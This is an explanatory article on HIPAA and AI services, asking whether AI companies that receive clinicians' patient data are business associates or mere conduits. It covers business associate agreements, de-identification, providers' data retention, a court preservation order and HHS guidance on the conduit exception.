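# Are AI Providers Business Associates, Conduits or Something Else When Clinicians Enter Patient Data?

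## What does US health privacy law require when patient data goes to an outside company?

US federal law limits what doctors, hospitals and health insurers may do with patient information, and some of those limits extend to the outside companies that work for them. Artificial intelligence services have added a large new class of such companies. For example, a physician might paste a discharge summary, the document a hospital writes when a patient goes home, into a chatbot to get a plainer version. This sends the patient's name, diagnosis and drug list to the chatbot company's servers. If the text leaks or the company keeps it for its own purposes, is the physician, the hospital, the company or more than one of them responsible?

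Intermediary liability is the general name for the question of how much responsibility a company bears when it stands between the person who sends information and whatever happens to it afterwards. An AI company that receives patient data may be a "business associate", the health privacy term for an outside company that handles patient data on a provider's behalf and owes duties for it. It may instead be a conduit, a carrier like the postal service, with almost no duties. Or it may fall outside health privacy law altogether, where consumer protection law and state law still apply. Plaintiffs in wiretap suits offer another category, the eavesdropper, and European law distinguishes a "processor", which handles data on a client's instructions, from a "controller", which decides what the data is for. For a clinician in the United States, the health privacy rules are the place to start.

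### Who must comply, and for what information

Those rules grew out of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which Congress passed to make health insurance easier to keep, fight fraud and move the industry towards standard electronic transactions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), the Act also required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass a separate privacy law in time. HHS issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000 and revised it in 2002. The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic information, and the Breach Notification Rule requires notice when unsecured information is breached. "HIPAA" usually means the statute and the three rules together.

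HIPAA applies to particular holders of information, mainly "covered entities". These are health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and health care providers that send health information electronically in connection with a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim. A therapist who takes cash and never bills electronically can therefore fall outside HIPAA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) includes in a hospital's "workforce" its employees, such as employed physicians, as well as volunteers, trainees and anyone else whose work the hospital directly controls, paid or not. When a resident pastes a discharge summary into a chatbot, the covered entity is the hospital, whereas a physician in solo practice who bills electronically is personally the covered entity.

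Business associates are the second and last group that HIPAA regulates. HHS tells the public that a company in neither group does not have to comply with HIPAA, however sensitive the data it holds. In its *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), known as the Omnibus Rule, HHS responded to a suggestion that it extend the Privacy Rule to everyone who handles identifiable health information. It replied that it could regulate only the entities Congress had named.

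HIPAA protects what it calls protected health information (PHI). Health information relates to a person's past, present or future health, the care they receive, or payment for that care. It is "individually identifiable" if a provider, plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received it and it identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis for doing so. Nearly all individually identifiable health information is PHI, whether it is on paper, electronic or spoken. The exceptions include a covered entity's employment records and records of people who died more than fifty years ago. Information can be PHI even if it doesn't include a diagnosis. For example, HHS reasoned in 2013 that a name or address alone is PHI if it is tied to a covered entity, because it shows that the person received services there.

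### When patient data may go to a vendor

HIPAA distinguishes the "use" of protected health information (PHI) within the entity that holds it from "disclosure", which is any release, transfer or provision of access to someone outside that entity. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, without any outside company receiving the data, is using PHI, while a physician who pastes the same text into a commercial chatbot is disclosing it. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Hart, treats entering even a routine chart note into a chatbot as a disclosure.

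Such a disclosure must meet requirements on both its purpose and its recipient. A covered entity does not need the patient's permission to use or disclose PHI for treatment, payment or its "health care operations", roughly the work of running and checking a health care business. But under the Privacy Rule text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it may let a business associate have PHI only if it first obtains "satisfactory assurance" that the company will safeguard it. The covered entity must document that assurance in writing, usually in a business associate agreement (BAA). Holland & Hart warn providers against assuming that "treatment" is a safe harbour, since a physician treating a patient in good faith can still make an unlawful disclosure by sending the chart to a company with no BAA.

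The consequences fall first on the covered entity. An impermissible disclosure, intentional or not, counts as a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The covered entity must notify the patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. Holland & Hart gives the example of a clinician who uses the hospital's approved AI tool at work and later opens the same chatbot on a personal phone, where the screen looks identical but no BAA covers the account.

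Some records need more than a BAA. Psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps apart from the main chart, generally cannot be shared with anyone, including a business associate, without the patient's specific written authorisation. Separate federal rules protect the records of substance use treatment programmes. A programme that wants to send these records to a vendor without patient consent must add particular terms to the agreement.

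### The definition of a business associate

Whether an AI company needs a BAA depends on whether it is a business associate, as defined in section 160.103 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The main part of the definition, in the eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* as of July 2026, covers a person who, on behalf of a covered entity but not as a member of its workforce, "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI for a function or activity that the rules regulate.

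*A person.* The word includes corporations, partnerships and any "other entity, public or private". The candidate is the company that operates the AI service.

To be a business associate, a company must act on behalf of a covered entity. An insurer that pays a hospital's claim handles the hospital's PHI but acts for itself, so neither is the other's business associate. In 2013, HHS applied the same test to vendors of personal health records, the accounts in which patients keep their own medical information. A vendor that a hospital hires to offer these accounts to its patients acts on the hospital's behalf, but a vendor that only receives records from the hospital at the patient's written request does not, even if the two have a technical agreement about how the data should flow.

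A business associate must be outside the covered entity's workforce, so a hospital's own staff don't qualify. HHS lets the covered entity treat contractors who work on site as either workforce or business associates.

Under HIPAA, a company is generally a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains, or transmits protected health information (PHI) on behalf of a covered entity, such as a hospital. HHS added "maintains" in 2013 to include companies that only store PHI, even if nobody there looks at it. An AI service that takes in a discharge summary and returns a rewritten one receives PHI and probably creates some. Companies that only carry information can qualify for the conduit exception, which HHS describes as narrow.

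A business associate handles PHI *for a regulated function or activity*. The definition's open-ended list of examples includes claims processing, billing, quality assurance, practice management and "data analysis, processing or administration". Research is not one of the functions that HIPAA regulates, so a hospital can lawfully give PHI to an outside researcher it has hired without making the researcher a business associate. Clinical paperwork does count, and HHS gives an independent medical transcriptionist working for a physician as an example of a business associate.

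A company is also a business associate if it provides legal, actuarial, accounting, consulting, data aggregation, management, administrative, accreditation or financial services to a covered entity and the work involves disclosing PHI to the company. This services branch of the definition overlaps a good deal with the functions branch, and an AI company that summarises charts might meet both.

The definition of a business associate also includes companies that transmit PHI and need routine access to it, as well as subcontractors. It excludes a health care provider that receives PHI to treat the patient, which is why a hospital can send a chart to a specialist without a BAA. That exception does not cover an AI company that neither furnishes health care nor bills for it. Since 2013, HHS's position has been that a company that meets the definition is a business associate, with or without a contract.

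### What the agreement is for

According to HHS, a covered entity may share PHI with a business associate to get help with its own health care functions, but not for the vendor's independent use, except as needed for the vendor's own proper management and administration. The BAA must state what the vendor may do with the information and, with limited exceptions, cannot permit anything the covered entity could not lawfully do itself.

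Once vendors came under direct regulation, several commenters asked HHS why the contract was still needed. HHS answered that Congress had tied a vendor's liability to the uses its agreement allows, so without an agreement there would be no specific limits to enforce. Some duties, such as correcting a patient's record on request, bind a vendor only by contract. The parties also need to settle practical matters, such as what the vendor should do when a patient asks it directly for a copy of a record. Finally, the agreement notifies the company that it is a business associate. That notice may matter more for an AI company than HHS anticipated, because its customers include people outside health care as well as clinicians.

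### Direct liability since 2013

In HIPAA's first years, if a vendor such as a billing company misused a hospital's patient records, the hospital could enforce or end the contract. The regulator could pursue the hospital but could not act directly against the vendor. HHS wrote in 2002 guidance, revised in 2003, that the Privacy Rule "applies only to covered entities".

Congress changed this in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, enacted on February 17, 2009. The Act funded a national move to electronic records and made business associates directly liable for parts of HIPAA. HHS proposed rules to carry it out in July 2010, published the final Omnibus Rule on January 25, 2013, and gave covered entities and business associates until September 23 of that year to comply. HHS estimated that the change affected between 250,000 and 500,000 business associates.

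HHS currently lists ten failures for which it can act directly against a business associate. The ones that matter most to an AI company are using or disclosing PHI impermissibly, not complying with the Security Rule, not reporting a breach to the customer, not limiting PHI to the minimum necessary, and not signing BAAs with its own subcontractors. The others are obstructing an HHS investigation, retaliating against people who complain, not providing an electronic copy of a record when the BAA requires it, failing in certain circumstances to account for past disclosures, and tolerating a subcontractor's material breach of its BAA.

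The vendor must follow the rest of the Privacy Rule only where its contract requires it, and the covered entity that hired it remains responsible under HIPAA. For example, HHS says that if a health plan hires an administrator to send out its privacy notices and they go out late, the administrator has broken its contract, but the plan has violated HIPAA. HIPAA also caps the fee for giving patients copies of their records, and if a vendor overcharges, HHS can act only against the covered entity.

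The Omnibus Rule also extended the definition of business associate to any subcontractor to which a business associate delegates work involving PHI, and to that subcontractor's own subcontractors, "no matter how far 'down the chain' the information flows", as HHS put it. Each company signs a contract with the next, and the hospital needs one only with the first. Many commenters objected that Congress had never intended this. HHS answered that protection would otherwise lapse as soon as a vendor passed the work to another company. HHS gave the example of a shredding company, but the rule also fits the AI market closely, because a firm that sells clinicians a note-writing tool (an application vendor) often sends the text to another firm that runs the underlying model (a model provider).

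Three sets of officials enforce the privacy laws that apply to these companies. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at HHS investigates HIPAA violations, imposes civil penalties and refers possible crimes to the Department of Justice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive privacy promises whether or not the company is subject to HIPAA. The HITECH Act lets state attorneys general sue over HIPAA violations on behalf of their residents, and they also enforce their own states' laws.

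### Sending less, or sending nothing identifiable

A clinician can avoid the question by sending properly "de-identified" data, which is no longer PHI and so is not covered by HIPAA. The Privacy Rule recognises two methods of de-identification. In the first, a person with suitable statistical expertise determines that the risk of anyone identifying the patient is "very small" and documents the analysis. In the second, known as safe harbor, the covered entity removes eighteen kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

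The safe harbor standard requires removing much more than the name from a discharge summary. The admission and discharge dates must go, except for the year, as must the record number, phone numbers, any age over 89 and any place smaller than a state. The first three digits of a zip code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The same rules apply to details about relatives, employers and household members, so the daughter's phone number in the follow-up plan must also be removed, along with any other unique identifying characteristic. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that the list is out of date and that records stripped of these details may still be open to re-identification.

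A limited data set omits names, contact details and most other direct identifiers but may keep dates, towns and zip codes. It is still PHI, but a covered entity can send one to a vendor for health care operations under a data use agreement, a lighter contract that takes the place of a full BAA.

When the data stays identifiable, the "minimum necessary" standard requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request no more PHI than the purpose needs. They may not disclose an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify needing all of it. Holland & Hart say that pasting a whole chart into a chatbot to draft one letter probably goes too far. The standard's treatment exemption covers only disclosures "to or requests by a health care provider for treatment", and a company that only runs a chatbot is not a health care provider. Holland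 & Hart describe the exemption more broadly, as covering disclosures for treatment, which would include much of what clinicians ask chatbots to do. On the regulation's wording, a physician who consults an AI service about a patient's care should still leave out whatever the service does not need, even with a BAA in place.

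## What happens to patient data once a clinician enters it into an AI service?

Suppose the physician pastes the discharge summary into a chatbot and asks for a version the patient can follow. The prompt sent to the model consists of the typed instruction, the pasted text, any attached files and usually the earlier messages in the conversation. The company's computers have to read all of it to produce an answer. How many copies remain afterward, and for how long, depends mostly on the kind of account the physician used.

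### Four ways of reaching a model

Some clinicians use a consumer account, which they open themselves on the company's standard terms, without a BAA. Others use a contracted workspace, which the health organisation has bought under a BAA. An embedded model powers an application vendor's product, such as a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The vendor often reaches its model provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A local model runs entirely on the organisation's own machines.

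| Arrangement | Who processes the readable text | Who may keep a copy | Contract for patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Model provider | Model provider, on consumer terms | None |
| Contracted workspace | Model provider | Model provider, on terms the organisation has agreed | BAA between organisation and model provider |
| Embedded model | Application vendor and model provider, sometimes with a cloud company between them | Any of these companies | One BAA between organisation and vendor, then one for each further company down the chain |
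| Local model | The organisation | The organisation | None needed |

Vendors also use the word "local" for programs that run on the user's computer but send text over the internet to a model the vendor runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its programs Claude Code and Cowork as running in "local mode" when the session runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar program called Codex Local. A hospital that installs any of these programs is disclosing whatever patient data the program sends, just as it would through a web page.

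### From the keyboard to the answer

The first copy may stay on the clinician's own device. OpenAI warns in its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (March 27, 2026) that its app or a browser session may store some data there, such as edits in progress. It leaves the customer to secure and encrypt phones and laptops.

The text then travels over an encrypted connection, which protects it from anyone tapping the line but not from the provider, because the model needs readable text. Decryption may also involve another company. For example, OpenAI uses the network firm Cloudflare to decrypt requests within a chosen region when customers send them to OpenAI's US or European addresses.

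The model breaks the readable text into short pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers and computes its reply one token at a time. Automated programs called classifiers also check requests for signs of misuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack. This may take a few seconds, and whether holding the data so briefly could make the company a conduit is a separate legal question.

Some data remains after the reply is sent, even when nobody has chosen to save the conversation. If many requests begin with the same long text, the provider can save time by reusing its earlier calculations for that text, which is called prompt caching. OpenAI may keep these calculations, encrypted, on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. It keeps spoken replies for an hour so that a conversation can continue, and stores responses for about ten minutes when a customer's software runs a long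 job in the background.

Logs usually last longer. By default, OpenAI records API use in abuse monitoring logs, which may contain the prompt and response, and keeps them for up to 30 days. It separately stores what a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file, often until the customer deletes it. A vendor whose note-writing tool uploads recordings as files therefore has to delete them itself.

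People may read some of the logged data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers its most capable models, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in particular cases, such as when a classifier has flagged the content, and each occasion is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Consumer accounts can be much more open. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, including contractors, read some chats with its Gemini chatbot to improve Google's services. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before contractors see it. If a physician pastes in a discharge summary, this removes the link to the physician, but the patient's name is in the text.

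Training is the hardest use of patient data to undo. Google trains models on saved consumer chats unless the user turns off the Keep Activity setting. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and later deleting a chat or withdrawing permission does not remove the data from models already trained. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in.

AI services rarely erase data as soon as a user deletes it. A deleted Claude conversation disappears from the screen at once but can remain on Anthropic's storage systems for up to 30 days.

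When an application embeds another company's model, the application vendor may hold the recording, transcript and draft note of a visit while the model provider holds its own logs. If the vendor reaches the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, data retained for Anthropic's most capable models stays with the cloud company. A hospital that asks only how long the vendor keeps data can miss copies held by the model provider or cloud company.

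### Which products come with a BAA

OpenAI's March guide forms part of its BAA, and customers without a BAA may not use OpenAI's services with PHI. The BAA doesn't cover the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro) or ChatGPT Business. Anthropic offers no BAA for its individual plans or its Team plan. A small practice that pays for ChatGPT Business or Claude Team therefore can't put patient data in it, even though both plans are meant for work.

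OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, a list newer than the guide, includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT Enterprise with the Regulated Workspace setting, ChatGPT for Clinicians, the API with reduced logging, and versions for government customers. An application vendor can get a BAA for the API without an enterprise agreement. OpenAI lets the vendor handle PHI from several covered entities at once, but the vendor must have each entity's permission and delete that entity's data if the permission ends.

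Even within an eligible product, OpenAI's BAA covers only some features, including ordinary chat, projects and voice. It excludes others, such as "improved memory", which draws on the user's past chats, and scheduled tasks that respond to events in connected apps. Administrators can switch these on, but only for work without PHI. OpenAI adds that a feature it lists as neither covered nor excluded is not automatically covered.

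The rules also change quickly. In March, OpenAI told ordinary Enterprise customers not to use web search with PHI because searches could send information to outside search companies. It now runs searches from eligible ChatGPT workspaces against its own index and sends no queries to outside search providers. On the API, however, the BAA still doesn't cover live web search and can cover only a version that works offline from stored pages. A hospital policy that allows or forbids all web search will therefore be wrong for one of these products.

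In its March guide, OpenAI bars PHI from support requests, including screenshots, and from user profile and workspace names. Customers also may not use the service to maintain a "designated record set", which under HIPAA is roughly the records a provider uses to make decisions about a patient. Clinicians can draft a note in a chat, but the note has to end up in the patient's chart.

According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, only an organisation's Primary Owner can read and accept the standard BAA on screen, and the organisation cannot reverse that choice from its settings. API agreements signed before December 2, 2025 do not cover the Enterprise chat product.

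Anthropic sorts features into those its BAA covers, those staff can use without BAA coverage, and those it disables. Chat, voice, web search and research are covered. The second group is the risky one because its features appear in the same product as the covered ones. It includes connectors to outside services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and add-on instructions called skills. Anthropic holds administrators responsible for how staff use these features.

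Anthropic has given two answers on whether its BAA covers Claude bought through Microsoft's cloud. It lists "Claude in Microsoft Foundry" among the covered services, but states in *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* that the agreement does not apply to services purchased through another cloud provider. A buyer would want this settled in writing before sending any PHI.

Google offers its BAA through the administrator's console of Google Workspace, its paid suite of office tools. The agreement covers a published list of functions, including Gemini in Workspace, but not third-party add-ons. Using the Gemini chatbot on a personal account falls under Google's consumer notice, which provides for human review. Microsoft's general BAA covers the business version of Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Azure OpenAI service, but not consumer Copilot.

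In a contracted workspace, data can also leave through tools that the organisation connects. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes plugins that fetch outside medical records, check insurance eligibility or draft prescriptions. OpenAI tells users to confirm that their organisation has the necessary agreements before they share PHI with the companies behind these plugins. A hospital that connects five plugins may therefore need to check five more vendors, even though the clinician sees only one chat window.

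### Accounts for individual clinicians

In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which falls between a consumer account and a contracted workspace. It is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, users sign up with a National Provider Identifier (the number US health providers use in billing) and a licence that an outside company checks, and OpenAI does not train its models on what they enter.

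Verification does not put a BAA in place. The clinician has to sign one in the settings, and OpenAI says not to enter PHI unless the clinician has done so and is "authorized to sign a BAA for your account". A physician in solo practice can sign as the covered entity, but an employed resident would not normally have authority to sign contracts for the hospital. The settings page cannot distinguish between them, so a resident could click through the agreement and believe the account was safe for the hospital's patient data.

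OpenAI lets clinicians open these accounts even when their employer already has ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians use a menu to switch between the new workspace and their existing one. A physician can thus have a personal workspace with no BAA, an individual one with a BAA and a hospital one under the hospital's BAA, all looking much the same. Only the hospital's workspace gives the hospital central control over access and features. Individual accounts don't include the plugin that reads charts from Epic, a widely used electronic records system, so clinicians using them have to paste or upload charts by hand.

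### How long the data stays

Retention periods vary more by account type than by company. The figures below come from Google's consumer notice, OpenAI's guide and developer documentation, and two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my data?* (personal accounts) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (commercial accounts).

| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
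| Gemini, personal account | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Claude, personal account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to two years if flagged for misuse |
| Claude Enterprise chat | Until the customer deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to two years if flagged for misuse |
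| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if flagged for misuse; shorter by agreement |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | The length of the contract | Shorter if the customer deletes the chat or sets a shorter period |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | No prompts or replies in the logs if OpenAI approves reduced logging; stored files often stay until deleted |

A contracted workspace can hold data longer than a personal account does. A ChatGPT Enterprise customer that never deletes anything may accumulate years of conversations containing patient data on OpenAI's systems. This is lawful under a BAA, but a breach could expose more data.

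Zero data retention, the strictest setting the providers offer, also has exceptions. With it on, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses for eligible API functions, but other functions, including file storage, still retain data. OpenAI may also keep the results of its safety checks indefinitely, such as dates, counts and scores, but not the text itself. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. These could include a paediatric clinical photograph flagged by mistake.

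In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models. It began keeping prompts and replies for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when an attacker tries hundreds of variations of a forbidden question. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that customers in regulated industries, including health care, found this hard to accept. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff see the content. Anthropic followed with a plan to hold the data used for monitoring in storage that the customer controls. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers zero retention for a limited time, according to its *Covered Models*.

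Willing attributes the resistance partly to privacy rules that forbid such storage. HIPAA does not forbid it, since a business associate may "maintain" PHI as well as receive it. Anthropic's BAA covers these models with the 30-day retention period in place, both in Enterprise chat and on an API account set up for HIPAA. A hospital might still prefer zero retention because stored data could leak.

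### When a court overrides deletion

A legal order overrides all of these retention periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. They argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but the district judge let the order stand.

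The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, the version for universities. A physician who pasted a discharge summary into a personal account that June and deleted it the same evening would have left a copy in OpenAI's legal archive. API customers with zero data retention were best protected because OpenAI had no logs of their data to preserve.

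On October 9, 2025, Judge Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective September 26. OpenAI went back to removing deleted chats within 30 days, but the logs it had already set aside remained available for the lawsuit, and it had to keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed.

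The same thing could happen again at any provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to keep business customers' and consumers' data longer when the law requires it.

### How many clinicians use these services

The most quoted figure, from the American Medical Association's 2026 physician survey, is that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) breaks this down into 72 per cent who said they had taken up at least one of the 17 uses the association listed, and 9 per cent who were not sure which ones their practices used. The 72 per cent is the safer figure, but it still combines uses that usually involve patient data, such as drafting discharge instructions, with uses that need not, such as summarising published research.

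Patients report much less AI use than physicians do. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, and 16 per cent said a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. Another 37 per cent thought none had, and 46 per cent did not know. Pew measured what patients believe, so its figure can't be used to check the physicians' answers. The results suggest that few patients could name the companies that hold their records or would know whom to ask. Seventy-two per cent said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI.

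Neither survey shows how often clinicians put patient data into accounts their employer hasn't approved. A December 2025 survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells reference software to hospitals, came closer. Of just over 500 clinicians and administrators, about four in ten had come across unapproved AI tools in their organisation, and nearly one in five had used one. Actual use could be higher, since people tend to under-report breaking their employer's rules. But the company sells approved alternatives to such tools and has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Some of those who used an unapproved tool may also never have entered patient data.

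## Can an AI provider be a mere conduit?

Letter carriers, couriers and internet providers can move patient records without signing a BAA because they are conduits. An AI company can argue that it is one too if it holds a discharge summary only for the seconds it takes to answer and no employee sees the text. The hospital would then need no BAA with the company, and the company would have no HIPAA duty to protect the text, report a leak or use the text only as agreed.

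### Where the exception came from

The definition of a business associate does not mention conduits. HHS described the conduit exception when it issued the original Privacy Rule in December 2000. It restated the exception in December 2002 in *Are the following entities considered "business associates" under the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, which explains that covered entities do not need business associate contracts with the US Postal Service, United Parcel Service or delivery truck lines. A conduit transports information and looks at it only randomly or infrequently, when the transport or the law requires it. HHS applied the same rule to the "electronic equivalents" of couriers.

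The department reasoned that the covered entity does not intend to disclose anything to the carrier, and that the carrier is very unlikely to see any particular patient's information. Both reasons apply to a sealed envelope, but only the second does much to support treating an AI company as a conduit. A physician who pastes a discharge summary into a chatbot intends the company's computers to process it, since the chatbot could not reply otherwise. But the chance that a person at the company will see that summary may be tiny.

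In 2009 Congress drew a similar line in the HITECH Act by telling HHS to treat organisations that transmit PHI for covered entities as business associates if they need access to it "on a routine basis". Its examples included health information exchanges, which manage record sharing between hospitals and other providers, and e-prescribing gateways, which pass prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies. HHS inferred that a company that transmits PHI without needing routine access is not a business associate, which matched its 2002 answer.

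### The two tests of 2013

When HHS turned the statute into regulations, commenters asked what "routine" access meant and whether it would include broadband suppliers. HHS declined to set a fixed threshold and wrote in the preamble to the Omnibus Rule that the answer depends on the nature of the service and the extent to which the company needs access to PHI to perform it (the need test). A telecommunications company that checks whether data is arriving may see some of it, but could carry the data without reading any. A health information exchange that locates patients' records for its members has to work with the information itself, so it is a business associate.

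Document storage companies argued that they were conduits because they did not view the records they stored. They had a good case under the need test, since a warehouse can store records without opening the boxes. HHS rejected the argument. It accepted that carriers and storage companies both have the opportunity to look at what they hold, but distinguished them by "the transient versus persistent nature of that opportunity". A courier might have a box for a day, whereas a warehouse might have it for ten years. This is the persistence test, and it is why HHS added the word "maintains" to the definition of a business associate. A carrier may still store data temporarily if the storage is incidental to delivery.

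HHS gave a similar answer when a commenter suggested that a vendor running personal health records for a hospital's patients was only a conduit because it had no access to the information. HHS replied that the vendor maintains the records, and that a vendor with access is a business associate even if it never uses that access.

A company can therefore lose conduit status under either test. A warehouse fails because it stores records persistently, even though it never needs to read them. An exchange can fail because it needs to read records, even if it keeps no copies. The same tests apply to subcontractors, so a model provider behind a note-writing tool is treated the same way as one the hospital hires directly.

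### Hosts that cannot read what they hold

Four days after HHS published the rule, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Conduit Exception Remains Narrow Under New HIPAA Rule* (2013) that HHS had not explained what counts as access when a storage vendor uses technology that prevents its own staff from reaching the data.

HHS said in 2016 that a cloud company hosting encrypted patient data is a business associate, not a mere conduit, even if only the customer has the key. HHS calls such hosting "no-view services." Encryption makes it much harder for outsiders to read the data, but it does not stop malware from corrupting the data or guarantee that a hospital can reach its records in an emergency. The Security Rule covers those risks as well as secrecy. A host can also break the rules without reading the data, for example by cutting off a customer's access to it.

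Business associate status is less burdensome for such a host than it may seem, because HHS lets the host and the customer divide some of the security work. The host also does not have to report a breach if thieves take data encrypted to HHS's standard but do not get the key.

HHS also considered whether a cloud company could be a conduit like the postal service and answered, "Generally, no." It limited the conduit exception to companies that only transmit data for the customer and store nothing beyond what transmission requires. A company that transmits a customer's data and also keeps it is a business associate for both services. An AI company that gives a hospital both a zero-retention API and file storage would therefore struggle to argue that the API alone is a conduit.

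This is the department's reading of the regulation. HHS's guidance repository has a copy of the answer, titled *Can a CSP be considered to be a "conduit"* (a CSP is a cloud service provider), with a disclaimer that the repository's contents "lack the force and effect of law". A company that disagreed could argue its case from the wording of the definition. However, the definition includes "creates" and "receives" as well as "maintains", which leaves an AI company less room to argue than the guidance might suggest.

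### The argument from zero data retention

HHS's answers on couriers, storage and cloud hosting all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so an AI company has to argue by analogy. Its strongest case would be its most restrictive product, an API with zero data retention and no human review. The text arrives over an encrypted connection, stays in memory while the model works, and is discarded once the reply is sent.

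Because this service keeps no records, it looks more like an internet provider than like the storage companies, which didn't qualify as conduits because they kept records. The company could add that an internet provider's equipment also handles every byte of every message, yet HHS doesn't count that as routine access. If access means a person's opportunity to look at the data, a sealed AI service may give people less access than a telephone network whose engineers sometimes inspect the traffic.

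HHS's reasons for regulating no-view hosts also apply less strongly to a service that stores nothing, because it has no records to lose in a flood or lock a hospital out of. It can still garble a medication list in its reply, but a hospital would usually treat that as an accuracy problem and have the clinician check the draft.

The argument is serious, but it mainly concerns how long data is kept. It also depends on the service keeping nothing, and OpenAI's zero-retention setting has exceptions, such as stored files and flagged images. Prompt caching is another difficulty because the saved calculations, though temporary, are there for speed and have little to do with delivering a message.

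### Why the model's need to read matters

A carrier takes something from one party and delivers it to another. A physician who wants a plainer discharge summary sends the original to the AI company and gets a different text back. The original has no other intended recipient.

One way to apply the need test is to ask whether the service would still work if the customer locked the contents. The postal service can deliver a locked box, and an internet provider can deliver a file it can't open. But a model can't rewrite a summary it can't read, so the AI company needs the patient's information on every request. That exceeds the random or infrequent access that HHS allows a conduit.

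Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it is much slower than ordinary computation. Even if a provider could run a large model this way, it would still be a business associate under HHS's cloud guidance. HHS applies that label to a cloud company that "processes or stores only encrypted" patient data without the key. The guidance also lists processing, alongside storing, as an example of what it means to "maintain" data. A provider that argues it only processes data, and so maintains nothing, would have to persuade a court that HHS has misread its own regulation.

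The closest comparison is telephone medicine. HHS's June 2022 *Guidance on How the HIPAA Rules Permit Covered Health Care Providers* explains when a clinician who treats patients by phone needs a BAA with the companies involved. A phone company that only connects the call is a conduit. The developer of an app that stores recordings or transcripts of the call for the clinician is a business associate. So is the developer of an app that translates the conversation for a patient who speaks little English, because the app creates and receives PHI.

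In the recording example, HHS relied partly on storage. In the translation example, it didn't say whether the app kept any data, and its reasoning didn't depend on that. It was enough that the app took in what the clinician and patient said and produced something new from it. A language model does very nearly the same thing when it turns a discharge summary into plain English. The plain-English version is also new PHI if it identifies the patient, and a company that only transports information does not create PHI.

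Misuse checks further weaken the claim that an AI provider is a conduit. A conduit may look at information when that is necessary to transport it or required by law. Reporting child sexual abuse material fits the legal exception. Automated misuse classifiers do not clearly fit either exception, because they scan everything and mostly enforce the company's own rules.

OpenAI requires a BAA for PHI, even on the API with reduced logging, so it does not ask customers to rely on the conduit exception. That is a commercial choice and does not show what the law requires. Still, if a smaller vendor says it is "only a conduit," a hospital should ask why it won't sign a BAA when OpenAI will. Under the HHS guidance, a company that runs a model to answer clinicians' prompts is not a conduit, however quickly it discards the text.

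### A service that hears everything

One awkward precedent is the telecommunications relay service, which lets people with hearing or speech impairments use the phone. A communications assistant types out what one person says and speaks what the other types, so the assistant follows the entire conversation between a doctor and a patient. HHS nevertheless decided in 2004 that the relay service is not the doctor's business associate.

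HHS concluded that the relay service is not a business associate because it does not act on the doctor's behalf. HHS did not call the service a conduit, and it is not one in the courier's sense. It is a free public service that anyone can use without hiring it or signing a contract, and its operators must meet federal standards, including on privacy. So full access to a conversation does not make a company a business associate if the company isn't working for the covered entity.

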